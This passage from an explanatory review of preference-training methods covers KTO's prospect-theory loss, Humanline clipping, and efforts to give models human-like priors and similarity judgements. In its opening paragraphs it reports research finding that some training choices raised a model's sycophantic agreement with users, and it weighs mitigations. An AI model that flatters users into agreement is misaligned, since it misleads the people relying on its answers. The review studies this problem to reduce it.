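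Unlike a judge, which can only reward what shows in the answers, the size rule rewards everything that distinguishes one model from the other, so it can reward a trait that no answer in the data displays. Even this difference is one of degree. Training on GPT-4.1's choices raised Olmo 3's rate of sycophantic agreement from 12 to 21 per cent, possibly because more capable models tend to write better answers and also give in to users more often.

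Blank and colleagues recommend choosing two writers with similar rates of sycophantic agreement, or having a judge select answers from a large pool of models. Matching the writers works only for traits the developer has thought to measure. Using a large pool doesn't require the developer to anticipate those traits, but it loses much of the simplicity that made the size rule attractive.

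## Training objectives modelled on human decision biases

In 2024 researchers at Stanford University and the company Contextual AI changed the training loss itself, whereas ranking rules only supply the labels. They took the labels as given and used prospect theory's description of how people feel about gains and losses to decide how strongly each labelled answer should affect the model. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory in 1979 and extended it in 1992.

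### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky offered people gambles for money and found that their choices departed in regular ways from maximizing expected winnings. *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) lists four of these patterns. People judge an outcome against a reference point, so a $1,000 pay rise can feel like a loss to someone who expected $2,000. They weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, which is called loss aversion. They are less sensitive to changes further from the reference point, so going from $0 to $100 matters more to them than going from $1,000 to $1,100. They give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little.

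A value function describes the first three tendencies. It gives the felt value of ending up an amount $m$ above or below the reference point:

$$v(+m) = m^{\alpha}, \qquad v(-m) = -\lambda\, m^{\alpha}$$

The exponent $\alpha$ sets how quickly sensitivity diminishes, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of loss aversion. These properties are easy to confuse, but *Probabilistic Risk Sensitivity and Loss Aversion in Cumulative Prospect Theory* (2026) stresses that they are separate. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, the median $\alpha$ was 0.88 and the median $\lambda$ was 2.25.

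*Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) gives the example of a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of winning $100 and a 20 per cent chance of losing $100. It is worth $60 on average, but most people would accept much less to give it up. With $\alpha = 0.88$ and no loss aversion ($\lambda = 1$), the value function gives a price of about $56. Raising $\lambda$ to 2.25 lowers the price to about $30.

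### Kahneman–Tversky optimization

DPO needs two answers to the same prompt, but users of a chat assistant usually see one answer and click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) built a loss for such data called Kahneman–Tversky optimization. Each training example is a prompt with one answer, labelled desirable or undesirable.

To apply prospect theory, they needed a quantity to use in place of money, and they chose $s_\theta(x,y)$, the same log ratio of the model's probability to the reference model's that DPO uses. If training makes every token of a 300-token answer 5 per cent more likely, $s_\theta$ is about 15. A well-trained model should have a high $s_\theta$ for desirable answers and a low one for undesirable answers.

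The reference point is the average $s_\theta$ of the answers that the model itself now gives, which equals the KL divergence between the model and the reference model:

$$z_0 = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

A desirable answer therefore counts as a gain only if its $s_\theta$ exceeds this average. If the model raises $s_\theta$ in a crude way that changes all its answers, $z_0$ rises too and cancels the benefit. Generating new answers to compute $z_0$ would be slow, so the researchers use a biased estimate that takes less compute. They match each prompt in a batch with the answer to a different prompt, average $s_\theta$ over these mismatched pairs, and replace a negative result with zero.

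The power function in Kahneman and Tversky's formula made training numerically unstable. Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced it with the logistic function $\sigma$, which also flattens out far from the reference point in both directions. They also split $\lambda$ into a weight for desirable answers, $\lambda_D$, and one for undesirable answers, $\lambda_U$. The loss for a single answer is

$$\ell_{\text{KTO}} = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\big(1-\sigma(\beta(s_\theta - z_0))\big) & \text{if the answer is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\big(1-\sigma(\beta(z_0 - s_\theta))\big) & \text{if it is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

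where $\beta$ controls how soon the curve flattens.

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, the usual value, both weights are 1 and the reference point is 5. A desirable answer with $s_\theta = 15$ is 10 above the reference point, so $\sigma(0.1 \times 10) = \sigma(1) = 0.73$ and the loss is 0.27. The next training step makes this answer more likely. An undesirable answer with the same $s_\theta$ has a loss of 0.73, and the next step makes it less likely. The two updates are equally strong because the slope of $\sigma$ is the same at 1 and −1.

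Now suppose that the undesirable answer has an $s_\theta$ of 65. The loss is close to its maximum of 1, but the curve is so flat there that the push is about 80 times weaker. DPO instead pushes hardest on the pairs that the model orders most wrongly. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that ignoring such extreme cases helps if the label is wrong, but does harm if the label is right and the example is merely hard to learn.

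KTO still needs feedback, because somebody or something must label the answers. In most of the experiments, the researchers took existing preference pairs and labelled the winners desirable and the losers undesirable. The loss replaces an assumption about how people value outcomes, but faults in the data can still affect the trained model. When Blank and colleagues trained Olmo 3 with KTO, sycophantic agreement rose much as it had with DPO.

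### What became of loss aversion

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual explanation of KTO, which is that people feel losses more strongly than gains, so a thumbs-down should push harder than a thumbs-up. But it gives both default weights as 1, which makes the two pushes equal. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend leaning slightly towards desirable examples. They found that $\lambda_D n_D$ should generally be between 1 and 1.5 times $\lambda_U n_U$, where $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ are the weights on desirable and undesirable examples, and $n_D$ and $n_U$ are the numbers of each. With ten undesirable answers for every desirable one, each desirable answer should therefore get 10 to 15 times the weight of an undesirable one.

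"KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" suggests that most benchmarks reward good answers more than they punish bad ones, and that punishing bad answers more may suit tasks such as preventing toxic output. Kahneman and Tversky's $\lambda$ applies to outcomes below the reference point, while KTO's $\lambda_U$ applies to every answer labelled undesirable, whatever its $s_\theta$.

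The researchers tried several versions of the loss on a 7B model called Zephyr, using UltraFeedback, a set of AI-judged preference pairs. The table gives the scores on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks.

| Training | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 39.0 | 46.3 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO, equal weights | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO without a reference point | 49.5 | 49.0 |
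| KTO with $\log\sigma$ in place of $\sigma$ | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| KTO with a straight line in place of $\sigma$ | 42.0 | 6.1 |
| KTO, undesirable answers count double | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| KTO, desirable answers count double | 43.0 | 45.3 |

Counting undesirable answers double comes closest to the loss-aversion coefficient of 2.25 that Tversky and Kahneman measured, but it lowered the BBH score by 22 points. The reference point and the flattening on both sides of it improved scores. KTO therefore kept those two parts of prospect theory and by default dropped loss aversion, the theory's best-known part. Whether a model should share people's loss aversion is a separate question that depends on whether loss aversion is an error or a value.

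Some later methods build in loss aversion. *MDP-GRPO* (2026), which trains models to follow instructions with several constraints at once, gives a violated constraint more weight in training than an equally large success. It cites prospect theory but also argues that the resulting bias steadies training when the answers to a prompt get almost identical scores. If the method works for that reason, its resemblance to human psychology is incidental.

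### Human-aware losses

Ethayarajh and colleagues also claim that DPO and PPO, the reinforcement learning method long used to train chat models, already contained a model of human valuation. They call any loss with the right form a human-aware loss. Such a loss takes an answer's implied reward, subtracts the average implied reward of some reference distribution $Q$ and passes the difference through a value function that never decreases:

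$$v\big(r_\theta(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{Q}[r_\theta(x,Y')]\big)$$

The loss is then a weighted average of these values plus a constant. The reward $r_\theta$ is $s_\theta$ multiplied by a normalising factor. For DPO, the factor is $\beta$, the value function is $\log\sigma$, and the reference distribution is the rejected answer. With these choices, subtracting the rejected answer's reward from the chosen one's gives the DPO loss exactly. The slope of $\log\sigma$ is 0.88 at −2 and 0.12 at +2, so the curve is steeper for losses than for gains, as in loss aversion.

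The definition of a human-aware loss is broad and does not require loss aversion or diminishing sensitivity. To show that PPO qualifies, the researchers construct a mixture of the old and new models whose average implied reward is exactly zero and use it as the reference distribution, though no person would judge text against such a mixture. Rafailov and colleagues had already derived DPO from a statistical model of comparisons and a penalty on drift from the old model. The steep side of DPO's curve follows from that derivation, so its resemblance to human loss aversion may be a coincidence. The researchers say the name "human-aware" is an analogy with "hardware-aware" programs, which work around the limits of a machine, and does not mean that the loss is fully aware of human behaviour.

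The researchers tested whether the property shared by human-aware losses matters, using seven models with between 1.4 and 30 billion parameters. They compared two human-aware losses, DPO and a simplified PPO that learns from a fixed dataset, with two other methods. Conditional SFT trains a model to imitate answers tagged as good or bad, then asks it for good ones. SLiC combines imitation with a required margin between preferred and rejected answers. The human-aware losses did as well or better at every size, but the difference was statistically significant only from 13 billion parameters up. Comparing two methods of each kind can't show that the shared property made the difference, and the researchers acknowledge that the question is hard to answer.

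One result of this test led to KTO. The simplified PPO received only +1 for each winner and −1 for each loser, yet it matched DPO on every model except the largest. A crude good-or-bad signal seemed to be enough if the loss function had a suitable shape.

### KTO against DPO

In the original experiments, KTO matched or beat DPO on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters. Its lead was largest when the models had not been through SFT first. On 214 prompts, human judges preferred the KTO-trained version of Mistral 7B to existing reference answers 73 per cent of the time, and the DPO-trained version 62 per cent of the time. With GPT-4 as the judge on a larger set of prompts, the figures were 65 and 60 per cent, a difference too small to be reliable.

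KTO also worked without paired answers. When the researchers discarded 90 per cent of the desirable answers before training Llama-7B and raised $\lambda_D$ to 13.33 to compensate, KTO still outperformed DPO trained on the full data. It also outperformed DPO when they kept only one answer per prompt, which cut the training data by 72 per cent.

Ethayarajh and colleagues explain the results partly by disagreement in the data. Suppose that 60 per cent of annotators prefer answer A to answer B and the rest prefer B. With $\beta = 0.1$, DPO's ideal model multiplies the reference model's odds of A over B by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. If the reference model made B more than 58 times as likely as A, the trained model will still give B more often, even though most annotators prefer A. KTO has no such limit. With equal weights, it keeps making A more likely relative to B, however narrow the majority.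 The researchers consider this an advantage when data are noisy, but they warn that it would be unacceptable under many theories of fairness. A 60 per cent majority may reflect a real difference in what people want.

Later comparisons were less favourable to KTO. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, found that KTO gained about half as much as DPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. In 2025, Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a fixed set of answers, and KTO and DPO scored within a point of each other. By then KTO's main attraction was the practical one that it needs no paired comparisons. *ToolRec* (2026), which uses KTO to train an assistant to suggest queries, cites this as the method's primary advantage.

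### What clipping does

KTO leaves out probability weighting because users never see how likely a model is to give each possible answer. Liu and colleagues brought it back to explain why online training usually produces better models than offline training. In online training, the model being trained writes new answers, which a reward model or a program scores. Offline training uses a fixed set of answers from other sources and is much faster.

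The main online methods are PPO (proximal policy optimization) and its simpler successor GRPO (group relative policy optimization). In GRPO the model writes several answers to a prompt, and each answer's advantage $A$ is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes the tokens of above-average answers likelier and those of below-average answers less likely. Let $\rho$ be a token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the earlier version that wrote the answer. Both methods maximise

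$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

where clip replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of it. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) shows that this amounts to $A\min(\rho, 1+\epsilon)$ for a good answer and $A\max(\rho, 1-\epsilon)$ for a bad one. Suppose that $\epsilon = 0.2$ and a token had a probability of 10 per cent. If it belongs to a good answer, training raises the probability until it reaches 12 per cent and then has no reason to go further. If it belongs to a bad answer, the push stops at 8 per cent. A good token that has fallen to 5 per cent still gets pushed back up, because clipping only stops changes that have already gone far enough in the intended direction.

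The inventors of PPO introduced clipping to keep training stable. Liu and colleagues argue that it also imitates the way people misjudge probabilities.

### The argument behind Humanline

Prospect theory describes the misjudgement with a second curve, which turns the true probability $a$ of doing at least this well into the perceived one:

$$\Omega(a) = \frac{a^{\gamma}}{\big(a^{\gamma} + (1-a)^{\gamma}\big)^{1/\gamma}}$$

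For most people $\gamma$ is below 1. If it is 0.6, an 80 per cent chance feels like 60 per cent and a 20 per cent chance like 26 per cent. Weighting both the gains and the losses of the earlier gamble this way lowers its worth from about $30 to less than a dollar. The curve also gives extreme outcomes more weight and moderate ones less. If the 80 per cent chance of winning consists of a 60 per cent chance of $50 and a 20 per cent chance of $100, the $100 is weighted at 26 per cent and the $50 at the remaining 34 of the 60 per cent.

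Liu and colleagues assume that people misjudge the probabilities of a model's possible answers in the same way. They argue that training gives people the most perceived value when it samples answers according to the probabilities people perceive. They prove that the closer the training distribution is to the perceived one, the smaller the possible error in estimating that value. If people's perceptions roughly follow what the current model produces, the model's own fresh answers will match those perceptions more closely than answers from a weaker or stronger model, which would explain why online training works better.

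The model's own answers still have their true probabilities, so the researchers distort them by rejecting a token if the ratio $\rho$ falls below a constant times a random number. The random number is drawn from a $\mathrm{Beta}(\gamma, 1)$ distribution, which encodes the human curve. They then generalise this rule and add a similar one for large ratios. When they shrink the spread of the random numbers to zero, the thresholds become fixed, and training ignores every token whose ratio falls outside a fixed range. The clipped part of the PPO and GRPO objective also ignores these tokens.

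This last step departs from the human curve, which requires $\gamma$ to be at most 1. With $\gamma = 0.6$, the random number averages 0.375 with a standard deviation of 0.30. Clipping requires a standard deviation of zero, which the proof reaches by letting both parameters of the Beta distribution grow without limit. The theorem therefore shows that clipping and the human curve belong to the same broad family of sampling rules, but not that they are close to each other.

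### Two changes to training

Humanline adds two changes to an existing method such as DPO, KTO or GRPO. Every $k$ steps, it replaces the reference model, which normally stays fixed in offline training, with the model in training as it was just before its latest update. This is meant to reflect how people's standards change as the model does. Humanline also clips every token's probability ratio before it enters the loss, so GRPO clips twice. The limits need not be symmetric, and Chicago Booth's *AI Works Better When It’s a Little Bit Human* describes them as uneven limits that mimic human misjudgement. The setting that worked best allowed ratios from 0.22 to 4.48, which lets a token become about 4.5 times more or less likely. The researchers tested five ranges with DPO, and the other four did about as well, so these results don't show any particular human-like asymmetry.

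They tested the changes on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with UltraFeedback prompts. In the online runs the model answered the same prompts itself, and one reward model scored both its answers and the offline ones. The table shows the percentage of comparisons, corrected for length, in which GPT-4.1 preferred each trained model's answer to GPT-4 Turbo's.

| Method | Offline | Offline with Humanline | Online | Online with Humanline |
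|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | 17.4 | 22.2 | 22.5 | 22.8 |
| DPO | 18.1 | 24.8 | 25.0 | 26.8 |
| GRPO | 15.5 | 25.2 | 25.1 | 26.1 |

With the length correction, Humanline closed the gap between offline and online training for all three methods. Without it, online KTO still led Humanline by 19.5 to 14.7. The uncorrected gap was wider for Gemma-2-27B trained with DPO, where Humanline scored 61.4 and online training 74.2, compared with 67.5 and 66.5 after the correction. Part of the reported equality therefore depends on how the evaluation treats long answers.

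Humanline's performance also depends on the data. When trained with Humanline on answers written by a smaller Llama model, the Gemma model reached only 56.3. Answers to which the reference model initially assigned very low probability were poor training data. Liu and colleagues call the match with online training an empirical regularity that is not guaranteed.

Humanline saves time because it needs no new answers during training. On the same four processors, online GRPO took more than 12 times as long as standard offline GRPO, while offline GRPO with Humanline took only about twice as long as the standard version. Training with Humanline was therefore more than six times faster than online training. The saving could be smaller on large systems, which often generate answers and train at the same time, because the online runs in this comparison did not.

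For mathematics, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO, mainly rewarding correct final answers. Ordinary GRPO did significantly worse when the model wrote 64 times as many answers every 64 steps than when it wrote new answers at every step. With Humanline, the model reached 59.3 per cent on the MATH500 test on the less frequent schedule, the same as with new answers at every step. The researchers refreshed the reference model only every 12 to 24 steps in this experiment, because refreshing it at every step made training collapse.

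Most of the improvement in the instruction-following tests came from refreshing the reference model. Without refreshing, the results were as bad as those of plain offline training, and clipping was needed only to close the rest of the gap. So clipping, the change most directly linked to probability weighting, contributed less than refreshing, which was based on a general idea about shifting standards.

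### Did GLM-5 use it?

Chicago Booth reports that Kawin Ethayarajh, who helped develop KTO and Humanline, said the Chinese model GLM-5 used a scalable combination of online and Humanline training. The model's own report, *GLM-5* (2026), describes a similar method. When GLM-5 learned to use tools and write software, it trained on answers from slightly older versions of itself, and its developers set upper and lower limits on each token's ratio.

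GLM-5's stated reasons are stability and control of off-policy bias, the error that arises when a model learns from answers that a different version wrote. Its developers compare the model with the recorded probabilities of the version that wrote each answer, so they don't need to keep old versions. Humanline instead uses a regularly refreshed reference model, which produced most of the gain in Liu and colleagues' experiments. Limiting ratios was not new, since Liu and colleagues credit earlier work with asymmetric clipping. GLM-5 shows that a large developer found a related technique useful, which is weaker evidence than the remark suggests.

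### Explanations without psychology

Jung and colleagues offer a purely statistical reason why thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels can stand in for pairs. Train the model as a classifier whose score for an answer is the DPO reward, so that good answers get high scores and bad ones low scores. If a good answer has reward $a$ and a bad one has reward $b$, then

$$-\log\sigma(a-b) \;<\; -\log\sigma(a) - \log\sigma(-b)$$

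The left side is the DPO loss for the pair, and the right side is the sum of the classifier's losses on the two answers. The inequality holds because $(1+e^{-a})(1+e^{b})$ equals $1+e^{b-a}$ plus two positive terms. Lowering the classifier's loss therefore lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss, even though the classifier never compares two answers.

The same reasoning explains the reference point. If the good answer has reward 5 and the bad one 3, the DPO loss is only 0.13 because the rewards are in the right order, but the classifier's loss is 3.06 because it heavily penalises the bad answer's positive reward. Subtracting 4 from both rewards leaves the DPO loss unchanged and lowers the classifier's loss to 0.63. Jung and colleagues prove that the midpoint between the two rewards is the best amount to subtract. In practice, they subtract the midpoint between the average rewards of good and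 bad answers, which has the same place in their formula as $z_0$ in KTO. With this shift, the classifier did about as well as DPO on the Anthropic data, where KTO had done worse.

They also found that thumbs-up and thumbs-down can come from different kinds of prompts, a problem that neither prospect theory nor the midpoint addresses. For example, an assistant that writes well and programs badly will get most of its thumbs-up on writing and most of its thumbs-down on code. They correct for this by giving more weight to thumbs-down on prompts that resemble those with thumbs-up.

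Their proof does not cover KTO itself, whose loss uses $\sigma$ where the classifier's uses $\log\sigma$. In the tests with Zephyr, replacing $\sigma$ with $\log\sigma$ in KTO lowered the GSM8K score from 53.5 to 42.5, so the flattening of $\sigma$ matters at least there. But Ethayarajh and colleagues themselves give a statistical explanation for this too, which is that a loss that flattens out limits the damage from wrong labels.

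Clipping also has a well-known statistical explanation. When a model learns from answers that an older version wrote, developers can correct for the difference by weighting each answer by the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the older one. *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization* (2026) gives the exact weight for a whole answer, which is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If each of 300 tokens is 5 per cent more likely than before, the product is over two million, and a single answer can outweigh all the others. Developers therefore often weight each token separately and cap the ratios. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes such a cap as accepting a small bias in return for bounded variance.

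This explanation fits the mathematics result better than psychology does. A program checks the final answer, so nobody's perception of the model's abilities affects the reward, but the answers used for training can be up to 64 steps old. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that human utility seems irrelevant here and suggest that human biases may still help because the model reasons in human language. *LlamaRL* (2025) trains on slightly outdated answers and caps the ratios only from above, which it reports worked better in early tests than PPO's two-sided clipping. The best form of clipping may therefore depend on the training system.

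Developers could test the two kinds of explanation by removing labelling errors. If KTO works because it tolerates wrong labels, its advantage over the same loss with $\log\sigma$ should shrink. If it works because it matches how people value answers, some advantage should remain, and that advantage should be larger when people judge the results than when a program checks them. Developers could also compare a model trained with a value curve measured from people's reactions to text against one trained with a curve that flattens equally fast but doesn't otherwise match those reactions.

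For Humanline, the corresponding test would vary $\gamma$ while keeping the share of rejected tokens the same. If the psychological explanation is right, values of $\gamma$ typical of people should work best. Liu and colleagues came closest to this test when they compared their random rejection rule with plain clipping. Clipping did at least as well and was more stable, although it lacks the shape of the human curve.

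Testing a training objective with a measured curve would first require measuring how people judge text. Kahneman and Tversky's figures come from gambles with money, and Ethayarajh and colleagues write that people almost certainly judge the quality of text differently. They leave open which value functions and reference points would describe those judgements, and how much these vary from person to person and from topic to topic. Liu and colleagues take their probability curve from the same gambles because they think it isn't feasible to measure how people perceive the probabilities of all the answers a model could give.

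## Giving models the priors and similarity judgements that people have

KTO and Humanline change how strongly each answer affects training. Other researchers try to change how a model generalises, by measuring what people expect in a particular domain, or which things they consider alike, and training models to match. A model that generalises as people do should need fewer human judgements, because each one should apply to more cases.

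Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, give the example of a robot assistant whose owner penalises it for stealing candy. The owner wants it to avoid other harmful acts too, but the robot could instead conclude that candy is bad. A robot that groups actions as its owner does will also avoid stealing money, whereas one that groups them by the objects involved may keep stealing money and refuse to buy candy.

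A sense of similarity works like a prior, because a learner that treats two actions as alike predicts similar ratings for them even before seeing a rating for either.

### Measuring a prior one square at a time

People can rarely state their priors as numbers, although one proposal, learning the prior, does ask them which hypotheses are plausible. Rating every possibility is practical only when there are few of them, and even a four-by-four grid of red and white squares has 65,536 patterns. Harrison, Adolfi and colleagues (2020), in *Gibbs Sampling with People*, get round this by asking about one feature at a time. Kumar, Correa and colleagues (2022), in *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases*, applied the method to such grids:

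1. A program fills a grid at random and covers one square.
2. A participant sees the other fifteen squares and picks a colour for the covered one, so that a very simple rule could have produced the grid.
3. The program fills in the answer, covers a different square and shows the grid to another participant.
4. Once people have filled in all sixteen squares, the program records the grid as one sample and begins another round from it.

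Kumar and colleagues ran 100 of these chains for 15 rounds each, collecting 24,000 answers from 272 participants. They used the frequency of each grid to estimate how probable people find it.

An example with two squares shows why this can work. Suppose people assign a probability of 40 per cent to two red squares, 40 per cent to two white squares and 10 per cent to each mixed pattern. If they see that one square is red, the other should be red with probability 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1), or 80 per cent. If participants answer "red" 80 per cent of the time when they see a red square, and "white" equally often when they see a white one, the chain will show two reds 40 per cent of the time and each mixed pattern 10 per cent of the time in the long run. The chain therefore recovers the whole prior, although each participant answers only a small question about it.

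But people may not answer in proportion to their beliefs. If they always chose the likelier colour, the chain would reach two reds or two whites and stay there, as if mixed patterns were impossible. Harrison and colleagues therefore assume that people choose the option that seems best to them, and that how good it seems varies randomly from one choice to the next. For a standard kind of random variation, the probability of choosing option $i$ is

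$$p(\text{choose } i) = \frac{e^{\gamma \ell_i}}{\sum_j e^{\gamma \ell_j}}$$

Here $\ell_i$ measures how well the option fits, and $\gamma$ is larger when choices are less noisy. If $\ell_i$ is the logarithm of the probability people assign, the chain samples patterns in proportion to that probability raised to the power $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 2$, the two-square chain would produce two reds 47 per cent of the time and each mixed pattern 3 per cent. The method therefore recovers people's ranking of patterns by probability more reliably than the probabilities they assign.

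Harrison and colleagues tested the method on colours. Participants moved a slider to make a colour fit a word such as "lavender", and each person's setting became the next person's starting point. A separate group of 322 people rated the resulting colours as better matches than those from an older method, in which participants chose between two colours at a time. Researchers can also put a language model in the participant's place. In *Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2024), GPT-4 fills in the missing number of a colour code, so its associations can be compared with people's.

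When each answer comes from a different person, the chain describes the group and may not match any of its members. Harrison and colleagues warn that results from American participants may not hold for Japanese ones. The wording of the question also affects what is measured. Kumar and colleagues asked about simple rules, so they measured which grids people associate with simple rules, which is narrower than what people expect to see.

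### Grids that suit people and grids that suit networks

To test whether a model shares people's prior, Kumar and colleagues needed comparison grids that were statistically similar to the human ones but did not come from people. They trained a small neural network to predict a covered square in the human grids, which it did with over 99 per cent accuracy. They then used the network in place of the participants to generate new grids from random starting points. The human grids had 8.4 red squares on average and the network's grids 7.4, a difference that was not statistically significant.

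Both kinds of grid served as puzzles. A player starts with one red square showing and uncovers others, trying to find all the red ones while uncovering as few white ones as possible. Someone who recognises the beginning of a line or a letter can guess the rest. Because some grids are harder than others, the researchers compared each player with a simple strategy that picks random neighbours of the red squares already found. They ran it 1,000 times on each grid. A score of −1 means the player uncovered one standard deviation fewer white squares than the strategy's average.

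People did better on the human grids than on the network's. An agent that learned the game by reinforcement learning did better on the network's grids, even though it had trained only on human grids. So training on samples from people's prior had not given the agent that prior.

Kumar and colleagues then gave the agent a second task during training. While it played, it also had to predict a list of numbers that summarised a description of the full grid:

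$$L = L_{\text{game}} + c\,L_{\text{description}}$$

The second term is the squared error of this prediction, weighted by $c$. The researchers tried several kinds of description. People wrote between 9 and 12 descriptions of each of 500 human grids, often in terms of lines, shapes or letters. A template listed the row and column of every red square. A system called DreamCoder searched for short programs that draw the grid by moving a pen. In one version, it could save useful pieces of programs as new commands, one of which drew what a participant had called a "U shape".

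| What the agent also had to predict | Grids on which it did better |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Network's |
| The grid itself | No significant difference |
| Lists of rows and columns | Network's |
| People's descriptions | Human |
| Programs with basic commands only | No significant difference |
| Programs with saved commands | Human |

Compared with the agent that had no second task, the agent trained with people's descriptions did better on the human grids and worse on the network's grids. By this test, getting worse at what people find hard is part of becoming more human-like. A developer who only wanted good play on both kinds of grid might choose the agent that predicted the grid itself.

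The researchers tuned the plain agent's training settings separately, so the comparison with it is not entirely clean. The comparison between people's descriptions and the lists avoids this problem, but a language model turned both into numbers, and it may have captured "a U shape" better than a string of coordinates. The results with programs are harder to explain this way, because they involved no text. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the agent benefits from descriptions that compress the grid into abstract concepts, whether people or a program supply them. In support, they found that grids which people described briefly also had short programs, but only when DreamCoder could save new commands.

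All these results come from environments of only sixteen squares. The written descriptions cost $1,844 to collect, and Kumar and colleagues expect the cost to become prohibitive in larger environments. Programs avoid that expense, but someone has to design a set of basic commands for each new domain.

### Teaching vision models which pictures belong together

*Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) used photographs and much larger models. It starts from the observation that vision models tend to represent two breeds of dog as similar but often fail to capture broader relations, such as that dogs and fish are both animals. One image classifier represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits because the photographs shared textures, colours or backgrounds.

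The human data came from an odd-one-out task. A participant sees three images and picks the one that differs most, which implies that the other two are closest to each other. The 2024 preprint by Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues explains how they turned these choices into training data. They took a large vision model as a teacher and learned a linear transformation of its internal representations. The similarity $s$ of two images is the dot product of their transformed representations, and the teacher's probability that images $i$ and $j$ belong together is

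$$P(ij) = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{s_{ij}} + e^{s_{ik}} + e^{s_{jk}}}$$

If a dog and a fish have a similarity of 2, the dog and a car 1, and the fish and the car 0, the teacher gives a probability of 67 per cent that the car is the odd one out. The researchers adjusted the transformation to match these probabilities to estimates of how people's choices were distributed, so the teacher's probabilities also reflect where people are unsure. A penalty kept the transformation from distorting the fine distinctions the model already made. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) had already reported that a transformation fitted this way also improves agreement with people on images not used in the fitting and on two datasets from a different kind of task.

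The teacher picked the same odd one out as people 61.7 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 33 per cent, and the highest possible score is about 67 per cent because people disagree with one another.

Muttenthaler and colleagues then used the teacher to label new images. They clustered the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, by the teacher's representations. A program drew two images from one cluster and a third from another, and the teacher gave its probabilities for the three. They could produce these labels without limit, and they trained other vision models, the students, to match them. They also penalized each student for moving far from its original parameters. Training on the teacher's labels is a form of AI feedback, so any systematic error in the teacher's similarity judgements will recur throughout the labels.

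For a more detailed test, the researchers collected new odd-one-out choices from 473 people. The table shows how often, in per cent, the students agreed with the majority and how often one person agreed with the majority of the others.

| Images in the triplet | Students before | Students after | One person |
|---|---|---|---|
| From very different categories | 36.1–57.4 | 65.7–68.6 | 61.9 |
| From the same category | 46.0–62.9 | 58.9–62.9 | 65.9 |
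| On either side of a category boundary | up to 93.7 | up to 93.2 | 89.2 |

The students gained most on broad categories, where they ended up closer to the majority than a typical person is, which is possible because individuals often depart from the majority. They also became less certain on the triplets that people took longer to decide. On broad categories, the correlation between a student's uncertainty and people's response times rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

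The training also helped with tasks that don't involve similarity judgements. The researchers gave each student a single labelled example of every class in ten image collections and had it classify the rest. Accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of student and collection, and in one case it rose to 2.7 times its earlier level. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that vision models misclassify more often than people do, every student improved, by up to 9.5 percentage points. Some of this gain may come simply from learning from a large teacher, whether or not its representations are human-like.

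The whole procedure depends on the original human data, which covers 1,854 objects, though Muttenthaler and colleagues describe it as small. To do the same for medical scans or moral dilemmas, a developer would first need a comparable collection of human judgements. The researchers caution that people's ideas of similarity may differ from person to person and between cultures, and that a technical system should not always copy people's imperfections.

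### Does a shared sense of similarity save examples?

Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, worked out how much a learner should gain from seeing the world as its teacher does. In their model, the teacher describes a new object by telling the learner which of two familiar objects it resembles more. The learner interprets each statement by its own sense of similarity, which reverses a share $\varepsilon$ of them. Information theory treats this as a noisy channel, in which each statement carries at most

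$$C = 1 + \varepsilon \log_2 \varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$$

bits of useful information. The number of statements the learner needs grows in proportion to $1/C$. At a disagreement rate of 10 per cent, the learner needs about 1.9 times as many statements as one that shares the teacher's view completely, and at 25 per cent about 5.3 times as many. At 50 per cent it learns nothing.

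Above 50 per cent the requirement falls again, because a learner that usually gets things backwards can reverse all the information it receives. The theory therefore predicts a U-shaped relationship, in which models learn quickly from few examples if their agreement with people is very high or very low.

Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 vision models with over 425,000 similarity judgements from about 1,200 people. They measured how well each model learned new image classes from 1 to 80 examples per class. The most human-like models did best, and the least human-like generally did better than those in the middle. The same pattern appeared on ImageNet-A. By one measure of alignment, the five most human-like models averaged 60 per cent accuracy on it, the middle five 10 per cent and the five least human-like 31 per cent.

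This fits the theory's prediction but may have another cause. The theory explains the success of the least human-like models only if they reverse people's judgements more often than not. A model can also learn quickly from useful distinctions that people do not make. The BEiT family of models had very low alignment with people but high accuracy from few examples. Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that human-like representations are often sufficient for efficient learning but not necessary for it.

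They estimate that alignment accounts for about 20 per cent of the variation in learning from a single example per class. Alignment was less predictive for learning to classify clothes, and even less so for handwritten digits, which look nothing like the photographs people had judged. They note that human representations may not help in fields such as protein folding, where a model needs to reflect physical laws.

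### From similar actions to similar ratings

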